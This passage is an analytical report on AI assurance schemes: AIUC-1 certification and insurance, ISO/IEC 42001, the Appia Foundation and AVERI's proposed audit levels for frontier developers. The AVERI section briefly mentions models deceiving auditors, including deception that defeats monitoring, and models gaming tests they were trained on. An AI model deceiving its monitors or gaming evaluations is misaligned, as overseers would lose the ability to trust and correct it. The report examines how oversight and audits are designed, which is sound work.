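The company that makes the agent pays AIUC an annual fee. The podcast's host guessed that fees started in five figures and reached six, and Kvist said this was broadly correct. Before signing a contract, AIUC compares the company's existing safeguards with the standard and estimates how much work remains. Large companies may need only a few hours of their engineers' time. But co-founder Rajiv Dattani said AIUC had worked in "a much more hands-on way" to put the required security measures in place at its smallest customer, a company with two or three employees.

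That help deserves more attention, because a tester that has helped build a safeguard is partly marking its own work when it attacks that safeguard. Schellman promotes its independence by saying that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, though its announcement with AIUC also offered clients "certification guidance". Advice may be the most useful part of the process for a three-person start-up. AIUC could keep advising clients and still protect the certificate's credibility by having someone else run the final tests for those it has helped.

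### From ElevenLabs to the accounting profession

AIUC started with young AI companies that wanted to reassure their own customers, then added assessors and better-known institutions. It had no large buyer to impose its certificate the way the card networks had imposed theirs.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | AIUC launches publicly |
| February 3, 2026 | Schellman becomes the first assessor |
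| February 2026 | AIUC announces an insurance policy for ElevenLabs, the first company it certified |
| May 6, 2026 | Fieldguide announces its certificate |
| June 30, 2026 | The Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to its public registry |
| By August 27, 2026 | Cursor lists AIUC-1 on its security page |
| October 19, 2026 | The AICPA and AIUC announce a joint offering |
| November 4, 2026 | Sensiba, previously a provisional assessor, announces full approval |
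| November 18, 2026 | BlackLine announces its certificate |

ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices, and Cursor is a coding tool. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, and UiPath have also been certified. Several companies announced that they were the first certified in a narrow category. Fieldguide (2026) called itself the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work, and BlackLine called itself the first for "agentic financial operations" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A scheme owner can easily reward seller anchors with this kind of publicity, because it can offer a different "first" to almost every early client.

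For a buyer, Cursor's change may be more informative. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found that Cursor's page had previously listed only a SOC 2 report, and that the new version added AIUC-1 and two certificates for ISO standards. Cursor evidently treats AIUC-1 as an addition to the older documents. This limits what AIUC can ask of its clients, because a company with three other credentials can drop AIUC-1 without much embarrassment.

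The Cloud Security Alliance, which had endorsed SOC reports in 2013, now lets companies with an AIUC-1 certificate display a mark in its STAR registry, a public list of cloud and AI providers' security measures that buyers already consult. Ada's customer-service agents, for example, appear with AIUC-1 in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*. The Alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, according to its announcement, and Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists Google Cloud, Cisco and MITRE as others. Its recognition therefore counts as a formal endorsement, but from an organisation that helped write the standard. The Alliance does not require companies in the registry to obtain the certificate.

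The AICPA's support could matter more. The joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Unlike the shoppers WebTrust relied on, corporate buyers already ask for SOC 2 reports, so a supplier can answer that request with a document that also covers its AI agents. Schellman and Sensiba already perform SOC 2 examinations, which makes the combination easy for them to sell.

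Bramwell reported that the AICPA and AIUC described the offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Independent" is an overstatement if AIUC still runs the attack tests and earns money from the insurance. Accounting firms also need AIUC's approval to do the work, which creates the kind of dependence that the AICPA had warned SOC 2 auditors about.

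### Certified companies that helped write the standard

Some of the first certified companies had also advised AIUC on its requirements. Kvist named Intercom, Ada, the coding company Cognition and the image-generation company Recraft among the "founding technical contributors". UiPath also joined as a founding technical contributor, and ElevenLabs is both a contributor and a certificate holder. In the terms used for older schemes, these companies were both seller anchors and founding partners.

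Dattani said that the companies AIUC certifies tell it which safeguards work well for them, and that AIUC feeds these into the standard. In TechIntelPro, Dattani said that UiPath was taking its expertise and "codifying it into a standard". Contributors therefore propose content, but AIUC writes the requirements. Merchants had a similar advisory role in PCI DSS and complained that it gave them no power. AIUC's contributors are in a stronger position, because a start-up with few certificates needs their names more than Visa needed any one merchant.

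A safeguard that works well for UiPath may be a good requirement, but it may also be one that UiPath meets at no extra cost and a smaller competitor cannot afford. The voice controls of January 2026 deserve checking for this reason, since AIUC added them shortly before it announced insurance for ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. But ElevenLabs knows better than most companies how voice agents fail, and new controls should have made its own audit harder. Telling expertise from favouritism would require comparing what contributors proposed with what AIUC adopted and what each contributor's product already did.

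Contributors also include academics, who have less at stake, and companies that sell safeguards, such as Virtue AI. These sellers might prefer stricter requirements than the certified companies do, because each new requirement can bring them customers.

### Advisers are not buyers

AIUC's consortium of security executives at large companies has grown quickly. Schellman reported more than 60 members in February 2026, Mindgard later reported more than 100, and Sensiba reported more than 250 when it announced its provisional approval. Dattani said in 2025 that members included security or risk leaders from JPMorgan Chase, the software company Confluent and Anthropic. An apparently unofficial page, *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, lists individual advisers and their employers.

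An executive who comments on a draft does not commit their employer to anything. JPMorgan Chase can let a risk manager help with the standard and still buy from uncertified suppliers. Mindgard's otherwise careful guide lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase with ElevenLabs as companies "signing up early", but elsewhere it describes Cisco as contributing expertise and JPMorgan Chase as helping to develop the standard.

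None of these large companies appears to have announced that it will buy only from certified suppliers. Some buyers do consider the certificate when choosing suppliers, if Kvist is right that AI companies will pay for extra certification because it "unlocks" contracts. But Zeltser, advising companies considering the certificate, treats buyers' requests as the clearest reason to apply and also explains why a company might apply without them. This suggests that most large buyers don't yet require it.

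The consortium could give AIUC the anchor buyers it lacks. If ten banks on it required the certificate for agents that handle customers' money, sellers would have a reason to apply, and the banks would have a reason to ask for tests they trust. For now, AIUC benefits from the banks' reputations without that pressure from buyers. Advisers can also be less careful about gaps in a standard they help write but don't need to rely on.

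### The case against one company doing everything

Zeltser accepts that AIUC-1 addresses risks that SOC 2 leaves out, and recommends treating it as useful evidence that somebody has tested an agent. His main concern is that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical evaluations, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

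AIUC could face a different conflict of interest at each point. When it writes a requirement, it may choose one that its clients can meet. When it tests an agent, a failure delays a certificate and perhaps an insurance sale. When it decides whether to certify, refusing could lose it a client that pays every year. The insurance side uses the same tests to set prices. If the tests miss a weakness, the certificate is wrong and the insurance is too cheap, and no separate team has a reason to notice.

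Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds and could go to another agency for a better grade. AIUC itself modelled its standard on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC has little competition so far, so a client that fails has few other certifiers to try. The pressure to be lenient would grow if a rival offered an easier certificate for agents, as Lerner and Tirole's model predicts.

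### The founders' reply

Kvist accepts that rating agencies went wrong but argues that AIUC differs because it has "skin in the game". When the bonds failed, Moody's lost trust but did not have to cover the losses. AIUC's income will fall if insured agents cause large losses. Kvist adds that insurers would then refuse to work with AIUC and it would go out of business.

The founders support this with history. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin helped set up a fire insurance company in Philadelphia, where new houses stood dangerously close together. Because the company paid when houses burned, it had a reason to set building rules and send inspectors. Around 1900 insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products and put its UL mark on those that passed. Trout makes the same argument for AIUC in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, writing that insurance rewarded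 safer building and punished recklessness, and could do the same for AI.

This is the best answer any scheme in this comparison has to the problem of clients paying their certifier. An insurer gains nothing from a certificate that hides a danger, because it pays if the danger causes a loss. It also has a reason to avoid pointless requirements, since these would drive companies to other insurers. But the arrangement worked in the examples because the insurer both bore the losses and paid for the inspection. AIUC gets most of its certification income from the companies it inspects, and another company bears the losses.

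### Who would lose money if an agent failed?

Dattani said AIUC would act as a managing general agent. Such a firm designs and prices policies and agrees to cover clients on behalf of an insurer, which pays the claims. AIUC's pay depends on the insurer's profit from the policies. Mindgard names the specialist insurer Beazley as one that backs AIUC's policies, but gives no source.

In an invented example, AIUC has 20 insured clients, who together pay $4 million a year in premiums. AIUC keeps $600,000 as commission, and claims come to $1.4 million. The insurer makes a profit of $2 million and gives AIUC a fifth of it, or $400,000. Then a company with an unsafe agent applies. Certifying the agent would bring AIUC $130,000 in fees and commission, but there is a 10% chance that the agent will cause a $10 million claim.

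If that happens, the insurer's profit disappears and AIUC loses its $400,000 share. A 10% chance of losing $400,000 is an expected loss of $40,000, so AIUC would still gain on average by passing the unsafe agent. The insurer would not, because its expected claims from the agent are $1 million. If the insurer would also drop AIUC after such a claim, and AIUC's future profits were worth $5 million, AIUC's expected loss would rise to $540,000 and it would lose money on average by passing the agent.

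So the insurer's readiness to leave protects buyers much more than the profit share does. This is close to Strausz's condition for honest certification, and improves on it because an insurer that receives a claim has both the money and the motive to find out whether the audit was poor. The insurer would be a stronger check if it also ordered its own tests on a random sample of agents before any claim arrived.

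The incentive also depends on certified companies buying the insurance, which they do not have to do. Kvist said only that the companies interested in certification and those interested in insurance "overlap a lot". Dattani thought that nearly every valuable use of AI needed outside testing but that some low-risk products could do without insurance. If the dictation company buys a certificate but no policy, AIUC earns the fee and faces no insured loss from the booking agent. A buyer convinced by the founders' argument should therefore ask whether the seller bought a policy for the agent.

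LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not pick their own safety auditors and that legally requiring liability insurance would put insurers' capital behind the assessment. Under AIUC-1, an insurer's capital backs some agents, but companies still choose their assessor and decide whether to buy insurance.

### How much do the policies cover?

The ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest. VentureBeat lists discriminatory hiring, intellectual property infringement and incorrect automated decisions among the failures AIUC's policies can cover. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an article that recommends the start-up to job seekers, reports coverage limits of up to $50 million and prices that depend on the audit's results.

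A $50 million insurance policy would easily cover the losses from an agent inventing a refund policy. But AIUC's argument for insurance, as Neely reports it, starts from the premise that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. The policy would pay a quarter of that, and neither AIUC nor the insurer would bear the rest. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding a risk from the policy, which does not make the agent safer. The certificate might cover six areas while the policy covers only some of the harms in them, and the incentive to be strict would be weakest for the harms left out.

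Harm to outsiders is the hardest case for the insurance argument. If an agent treats job applicants unfairly and none of them finds out, nobody makes a claim. The society area of the standard includes such harms, and it is one of the two areas where Zeltser says documents can be enough. The argument is therefore most convincing for losses that business customers notice and can prove.

### Too little history to judge

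Claims data would be the best test of whether AIUC certifies too easily, but there cannot be much yet. The founders said in November 2025 that insurers had no good record of losses from AI. Companies were absorbing small losses themselves, and older policies were often unclear about whether they covered AI at all. In place of claims data, AIUC uses an agent's failures in its attack tests to predict how the agent will behave with customers. That may be the only practical way to start, although the Underwriters Laboratories example relied on insurers knowing from real claims what was going wrong.

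AIUC announced the ElevenLabs policy in February 2026, so the oldest policy had less than a year of history by the end of November. Even a full claims record for that period would be weak evidence of how careful the certification was. If 20 insured agents each had a 2% chance of a large claim in a year, there would be a 67% chance of no large claims that year. If careless certification doubled each agent's risk to 4%, that chance would still be 44%. Dattani recalled that disputes over early cyber insurance took years to get through the courts, and AIUC could issue many certificates in that much time.

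Refusals to certify would provide evidence sooner. Zeltser and Mindgard both examine weaknesses in the scheme, and neither mentions a refused or withdrawn certificate. That is weak evidence that there have been none, because the announcements come from companies that passed, and outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate without knowing how many companies applied. Companies with serious gaps may also give up after AIUC first compares them with the standard, before formally applying, much as weak fisheries drop out before the Marine Stewardship Council's full assessment.

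It is also unclear what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. According to Mindgard, AIUC has not published a procedure or a deadline for fixing the problem. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. Otherwise, the hospital could rely in November on a January certificate without knowing that the booking agent had failed a test in September. AIUC could easily let buyers check by publishing the date and result of each agent's latest test, and the Alliance's registry would be an obvious place to put them.

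## ISO/IEC 42001 and the Appia Foundation: standards written by committees and consortia

AIUC-1 belongs to a single company, but two other AI assurance efforts divide control among many organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI, and certifiers in many countries audit companies against it. The Appia Foundation, a consortium whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has been drafting criteria for assessing AI systems since June 2026. Buyers already know ISO from other certificates, while Appia has to rely on its members' reputations.

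### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 through their joint committee on AI. It covers a company's AI management system, meaning the responsibilities, rules and records the company uses to control its AI. According to CEPA, an American think tank, a company has to decide who is responsible for its AI, consider what could go wrong, keep a record of its decisions, check how its systems perform and deal with any problems.

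Suppose the company that makes the hospital's dictation program applies for a certificate that covers its booking agent. It puts a manager in charge of the agent. The manager identifies the risk that the agent will read out another patient's appointment, and decides that callers must first give their date of birth. Staff then count how often the mistake still happens. An auditor can check all these steps from records and interviews. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so the company could pass with an agent that makes the mistake once in a thousand calls, provided it had assessed that risk and documented its reason for accepting it.

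Prescribing a management process is a reasonable way to write a standard for every kind of AI, since no single error rate would suit both a booking agent and a film recommender. A management process can also deal with changes to a product after the audit. But the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also prescribed management practices without performance targets, and its members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies. ISO/IEC 42001 improves on the original version of that programme by adding an outside audit. The auditor can confirm that a company follows its process, but that does not prove the process makes its products safer.

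Buyers may expect more from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than it provides. BSI (2025) reported that 63% of senior leaders in a survey said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. The certificate does not validate a tool, and CEPA points out that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. AWS, Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for only parts of their AI operations, so a hospital has to check that the product it is buying is covered.

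### Who checks the certifiers

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In July 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must know. In January 2026 BSI became the first certifier accredited by the UK Accreditation Service under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001. The accounting firm Aprio announced its own accreditation in July, according to O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

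Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began before the rules for certifiers existed. Those rules, ISO/IEC 42006, came out 19 months after the main standard, and BSI had already certified KPMG Australia by then. A buyer comparing two certificates should ask when each was issued and who accredited the certifier.

BSI, Britain's national standards body, has an interest in strict rules for certifiers because it sells certification. It also brought together the British experts who worked on ISO/IEC 42006. When it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, it was talking about its competitors. The warning was still reasonable, because hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and many of them develop AI themselves. BSI is also more credible because a separate body accredited it.

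Accreditation does not fix the problem that the company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the certifier. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also needed qualifications and a licence, but they still reported false readings. ISO/IEC 42006 will probably improve auditors' competence more than their willingness to fail a client.

### Did the large sellers bring in others?

CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. All six must have obtained their certificates between December 2023, when the standard appeared, and the second half of 2026. As seller anchors, they have probably made the certificate easier to recognise, because a purchasing department that deals with several of them will soon learn what it is.

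It is harder to tell whether they persuaded other sellers to apply. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that it is hard to keep rigid laws up to date with AI and that standards gave the company a structure for managing risk. That explanation does not depend on what Google or Microsoft did, although few companies would admit to copying a competitor. Customers' questions and the prospect of regulation could also have led many companies to apply at about the same time. Separating these causes would require comparing the dates of many certificates to see whether companies applied sooner after a direct competitor had applied.

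ISO depends much less on these companies than AIUC does on its early clients. It has thousands of other standards, and losing Microsoft as a certificate holder would not threaten its survival. It therefore has little reason to soften the criteria to keep a company certified. The companies can still influence the criteria by helping to write them. OpenAI takes part in the joint committee on AI, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. That does not mean OpenAI helped write ISO/IEC 42001, but it could help revise the standard.

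The certificate may also become less useful as it spreads. If every large cloud company has one, a buyer cannot use it to choose between them, only to rule out suppliers that lack it. Those suppliers are likely to be small companies, which CEPA notes may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

### The European quality-management standard

In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first European standard designed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, organise and document their quality controls. It addresses specific duties in the Act, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 deals with AI management in general.

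The European standard will have some legal force once the European Commission formally recognises it. Regulators will then presume that a company that follows it meets the duties the standard covers, and a regulator that disagrees would have to show why. This presumption of conformity would not extend to other parts of the Act, so good quality paperwork would not prove that recruitment software treats applicants fairly.

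A standard with this effect hardly needs an anchor adopter, because a company benefits equally whether or not its competitors use the standard. But the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, which gives companies less reason to adopt the standard soon. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, the European one to comply with the law and the ISO one for customers elsewhere. Large companies can handle the duplicated work more easily than small ones.

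### Who founded Appia

Appia aims to fill the gap between standards like these and the assessment of a particular AI system. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced it on June 17, 2026 with 13 members. The Appia Foundation groups them by what they do:

| Role | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Supply models, platforms or computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
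| Use AI in industry, energy, medicine, networks or payments | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
| Test, assess or certify AI | Naaia, Nemko |
| Insure AI | Armilla AI |

Appia's members write its specifications in working groups. One layer will set out what a system must do, and another will explain how to assess it. Appia has not decided whether to run its own certification scheme, and it says that meeting its specifications does not amount to complying with the law.

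All 13 are founding partners. To attract members, Appia says on its website that "early participation is the chance to influence the criteria".

### Votes and patents

Appia belongs to the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, which gives its projects a ready-made charter. The version for another project, the Trust over IP Foundation, has the same three classes of member as Appia: steering members, general members and contributors. So Appia's rules are probably similar, though it may have chosen different options.

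Under that charter, only steering members can sit on the steering committee. Working groups draft the specifications and the committee approves the final versions, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Standards & Community Specifications*. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs the support of three-quarters of the members who have attended regularly, and each company has one vote however many people it sends.

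If all 13 founders sat on the committee and attended regularly, a specification would need ten votes to pass. The four suppliers of models, platforms and computing could together block any requirement the other nine wanted, but could not pass one alone. The two assessors and the insurer, who might be expected to want thorough tests, would have three votes, too few to block anything.

A similar voting threshold helped LEED keep its strict criterion on wood, because members were voting on whether to loosen an existing requirement. Appia is starting with no requirements, so a high threshold makes it harder to add one, though it would also make a strict specification hard to weaken once adopted.

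The charter also bars members from publicly disclosing what happens in meetings unless the committee or working group agrees. A member can appeal a committee decision, but the appeal goes to the chair and the same committee. The Marine Stewardship Council, by contrast, sends objections to an independent adjudicator.

The patent rules protect users better. Without them, a member could get its own patented test written into a specification and then charge everyone who had to use it. Each working group must choose its copyright and patent terms before it starts drafting. Several options provide for free licences, but a group may also choose to grant no patent licence. A member that leaves generally remains bound by its patent promises for material that was in a draft 45 days before its departure. Appia says its specifications will be free to use, but some will refer to standards that users may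 have to buy from bodies such as ISO.

### Reusing evidence along the supply chain

Appia calls its most distinctive idea evidence pass-through. Suppose the dictation company builds its booking agent on a model from OpenAI. OpenAI would show that the model meets the relevant specifications. The dictation company would rely on that evidence and need to assess only what it had added, such as its instructions to the model and the connection to the hospital's calendar. The hospital would receive both sets of evidence.

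If 200 companies use the same model and a proper check of it costs $100,000, separate checks would cost $20 million in total, compared with $100,000 for one shared check. The shared check could also be much more thorough than any of the companies could afford alone. Model developers could answer hundreds of customers with one set of documents.

Companies that share a check also share its mistakes. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of missing a serious flaw in the model. If the 200 companies ran separate checks, about ten would miss the flaw, and the other 190 could warn them. If they relied on one shared check, there would be a 5% chance that all 200 missed it. An insurer covering all 200 products should worry about that outcome, because the claims could arrive together.

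The evidence may also not apply to the whole agent. A model that never revealed private data in OpenAI's tests might do so once someone connects it to medical records. Each company could meet the specifications for its own part while nobody tests the parts together. Appia leaves each company accountable for its own use of AI, which gives the dictation company some reason to test the combination, but only if the specifications require it or the hospital asks for it. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations calls for disclosing the system tested, its access to tools and the methods used to draw out its abilities. These disclosures would help the hospital judge how far the evidence applies, and Appia could make them a condition of reusing evidence.

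### What Appia has published

Appia launched with a white paper while members were still drafting the specifications. Nemko Digital (2026), part of one of the founding members, announced a full white paper and detailed specifications for August, a webinar and newsletter for September, and a conference or roundtable for the autumn. There is no clear sign that the specifications had appeared by early December 2026. A delay of a few months would not be unusual for such a project. The same host's specification for labelling the origin of digital images, which the Linux Foundation presents as fast, took just under a year.

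Until Appia publishes its criteria, nobody can tell whether they are weak, and no product can be assessed against them. The early members can advertise their support for common criteria without having met any.

Appia's specifications could eventually become ISO standards. The Joint Development Foundation gained the right to submit its projects' work for an international vote, according to the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation Adds a Path for Formal International Standardization* (2020). National standards bodies could then reject or change the specifications, though they would be starting from a draft written by Appia's members.

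### Are rivals more neutral than a single owner?

*Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* argues that if Google or Microsoft had written the criteria alone, it would probably have served its own interests. In a consortium, Google has good reason to object to a rule that only OpenAI's models can meet. The industrial members also buy AI from the model developers and want to know about its faults. In Dawson (2026), *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, the insurer Armilla AI argues that underwriters can trust evidence based on open criteria more than evidence based on a proprietary framework. Armilla competes with AIUC in AI insurance, so it gains if buyers distrust privately owned standards. Its argument is still good, because an insurer that uses a rival's framework depends on the rival's decisions.

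But competitors also share interests, and rivalry does nothing to prevent a rule that suits them all. All the model developers would benefit from cheap assessments, few public failures and requirements that newcomers find expensive. The card networks' council was also a group of rivals, and merchants complained that it made them pay for security while sparing the banks. Appia has a more direct conflict of interest, because several of its members are writing rules for their own products, whereas the card networks were writing rules mainly for other companies.

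The industrial members are the best check on this, but most of them both buy and sell AI. Siemens, for example, buys AI models and sells products that contain them, so a strict specification would give it better information about its suppliers but more work on its own products. None of the 13 promised in its launch statement to buy only AI that meets the specifications. If Mastercard and Siemens made that promise, they would become buyer anchors.

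### Who has no seat

Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said at the launch that AI now makes decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools, and that those people deserve criteria that "hold up to scrutiny". None of the founding members represents those people, and none is a hospital, school, government department or consumer group.

Appia plans an advisory board for academia, government and civil society. Merchants had this kind of role on the card networks' council and found it powerless. A civil society group could perhaps join Appia as an ordinary member, but it would need staff to follow the technical work. OpenAI has the resources to take part in at least eight standards and industry bodies besides Appia, but even one working group could be too much for a small charity.

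A seat on the steering committee would give such a group one vote, far too few to block a weak specification, but the group could see drafts and object before the committee approved them. Fairtrade gave producers half the votes. Appia could reserve several seats for people affected by AI decisions and pay for their time.

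## AVERI and outside audits of frontier developers

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026, wants outsiders to audit the companies that train the most capable AI models. It designs and promotes such audits but does not certify anyone. Its proposed audits would cover a whole company, including unreleased models, whereas Appia's specifications are for AI systems. A few outside evaluators already test some frontier developers' models, on terms each company negotiates separately.

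### A market with about seven clients

Very few companies could buy a frontier AI audit. AVERI launched with a paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), that defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Its comparison of developers' safety policies names seven companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Chinese developers would lengthen the list, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release.

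In other fields, a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that worked for all seven companies, each paying the same, would get about 14% of its fees from each, or 17% if one left. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors of frontier developers may need a higher limit or other kinds of work. A large accounting firm could easily stay under the limit because it has thousands of other clients.

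There is not much money in the market either. By the paper's very rough estimate, a fairly thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. If each of the seven companies bought one a year for $1 million, the whole profession would earn $7 million a year. That gives little reason to train auditors, especially when people with the right skills can earn more at the companies they would audit.

An auditor also needs each developer's permission to see its unreleased models and internal records. A SOC 2 auditor that loses a software company as a client can find a similar one, but an evaluator that offends OpenAI can't replace the access it loses. Pooled payment, which worked in Gujarat as part of a larger package, would remove the pressure from fees, but an evaluator would still have a reason to soften a finding if it wanted to see the developer's next model.

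Having so few clients makes it easier for an auditor to reach critical mass. In the hypothetical market of 100 sellers, thirty had to go first before any buyer responded, but here three would be over 40% of frontier developers. However, each of those three could bargain over what the auditor sees and publishes.

### A think tank with plans for a few pilots

Miles Brundage, AVERI's co-founder, left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years. He told Kahn that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules" (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to carry out the audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes plans for some pilot audits, meant to show that an audit can be done rather than to build a business.

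AVERI is therefore closer to a scheme owner than to an assessor, though it has no scheme yet. AVERI and METR helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, and AVERI staff helped write the forum's AEF-1, a first standard for how evaluators should work. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when a developer must show auditors how it trained a model.

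At launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the foundation Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, AIUC, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. No donor provided more than half.

Two of these funding sources have a stake in the result. AIUC prices insurance for agents that run on other companies' models, so it would gain from audits of those models. Two of its staff are also among the paper's dozens of authors. Developers' employees might be donating because they are worried about what they have seen at work, as Brundage suggested, but they often own shares in their employers and would lose money if an audit went badly. Neither gift is large enough to control AVERI, and AVERI does not decide whether anyone passes.

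AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits. This policy is sensible because testing a model requires running it, and credits cannot pay salaries. A developer could withdraw its credits, but AVERI could then use donors' money to pay for the same tests if the model was on public sale.

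### What would count as an audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a review by outsiders with deep and secure access to confidential information. The auditors check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

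They want auditors to examine the company as a whole because an accurate report on one model can mislead. A developer might sell a well-protected chatbot while its own staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. An auditor who tested only the chatbot could write a correct report with almost no information about the larger danger. The report could also be out of date within a week if the developer gave the chatbot a new tool.

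Because no auditor can check everything, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of a model, tested from outside, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
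| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the model's inner workings, safety records, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

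An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for releasing the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year and the top two levels to be practical in 2027 at the earliest. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

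The levels measure how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, so an AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. Buyers who know LEED's Silver and Gold will probably misread the levels as safety ratings, and a developer could advertise "AAL-2" without mentioning what the auditor concluded. Companies came to advertise SOC 2 reports in much the same way, although those have no pass mark either.

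### Keeping auditors independent

The paper's rules on independence come mostly from financial auditing. A lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and people who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on an audit. Firms should keep audits separate from consulting. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for an auditor with lenient terms.

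How auditors should be paid is less settled. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the audit's result, and that at AAL-3 it must come from someone other than the developer. They list insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources. They do not choose among these, but call for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Most of its board would not need to come from AI, but it should include significant representation from outside both the AI and audit industries. An inspector that can repeat an audit is the closest equivalent to the re-checks in Gujarat.

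If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the developer in its report, as financial auditors already do. This would discourage secrecy, but an auditor who hopes to be invited back may be reluctant to do it, so an outside inspector probably needs to enforce the rule.

### How evaluators get access now

In January 2026, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those with more had usually signed a confidential contract for one piece of work. They often had only days or a few weeks to do it, and companies often declined to promise not to train on their test questions. A model that has seen the questions may do well on the next test without being any safer.

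METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had run pilots with deeper access. The deepest arrangements, which also included work by British and American government institutes, let evaluators read a model's written reasoning, test versions without the usual refusals and see some confidential documents. Both organisations are small; the paper puts METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20.

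Evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay for evaluations. Donations and developers' fees both fund the field. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. FAR.AI, another non-profit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges the companies it works with to avoid subsidising them. That is a fair reason, since these are some of the richest start-ups in the world. But an evaluator that works for free doesn't lose income if a developer cuts off its access.

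An evaluator's contract determines what it may publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether those assessors are free to discuss their work. AEF-1 covers disclosure of limits on access and publication, so an evaluator that follows it should be able to report that a developer withheld something. But if a developer turns an evaluator away at the start, there is no report in which to disclose the refusal. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer.

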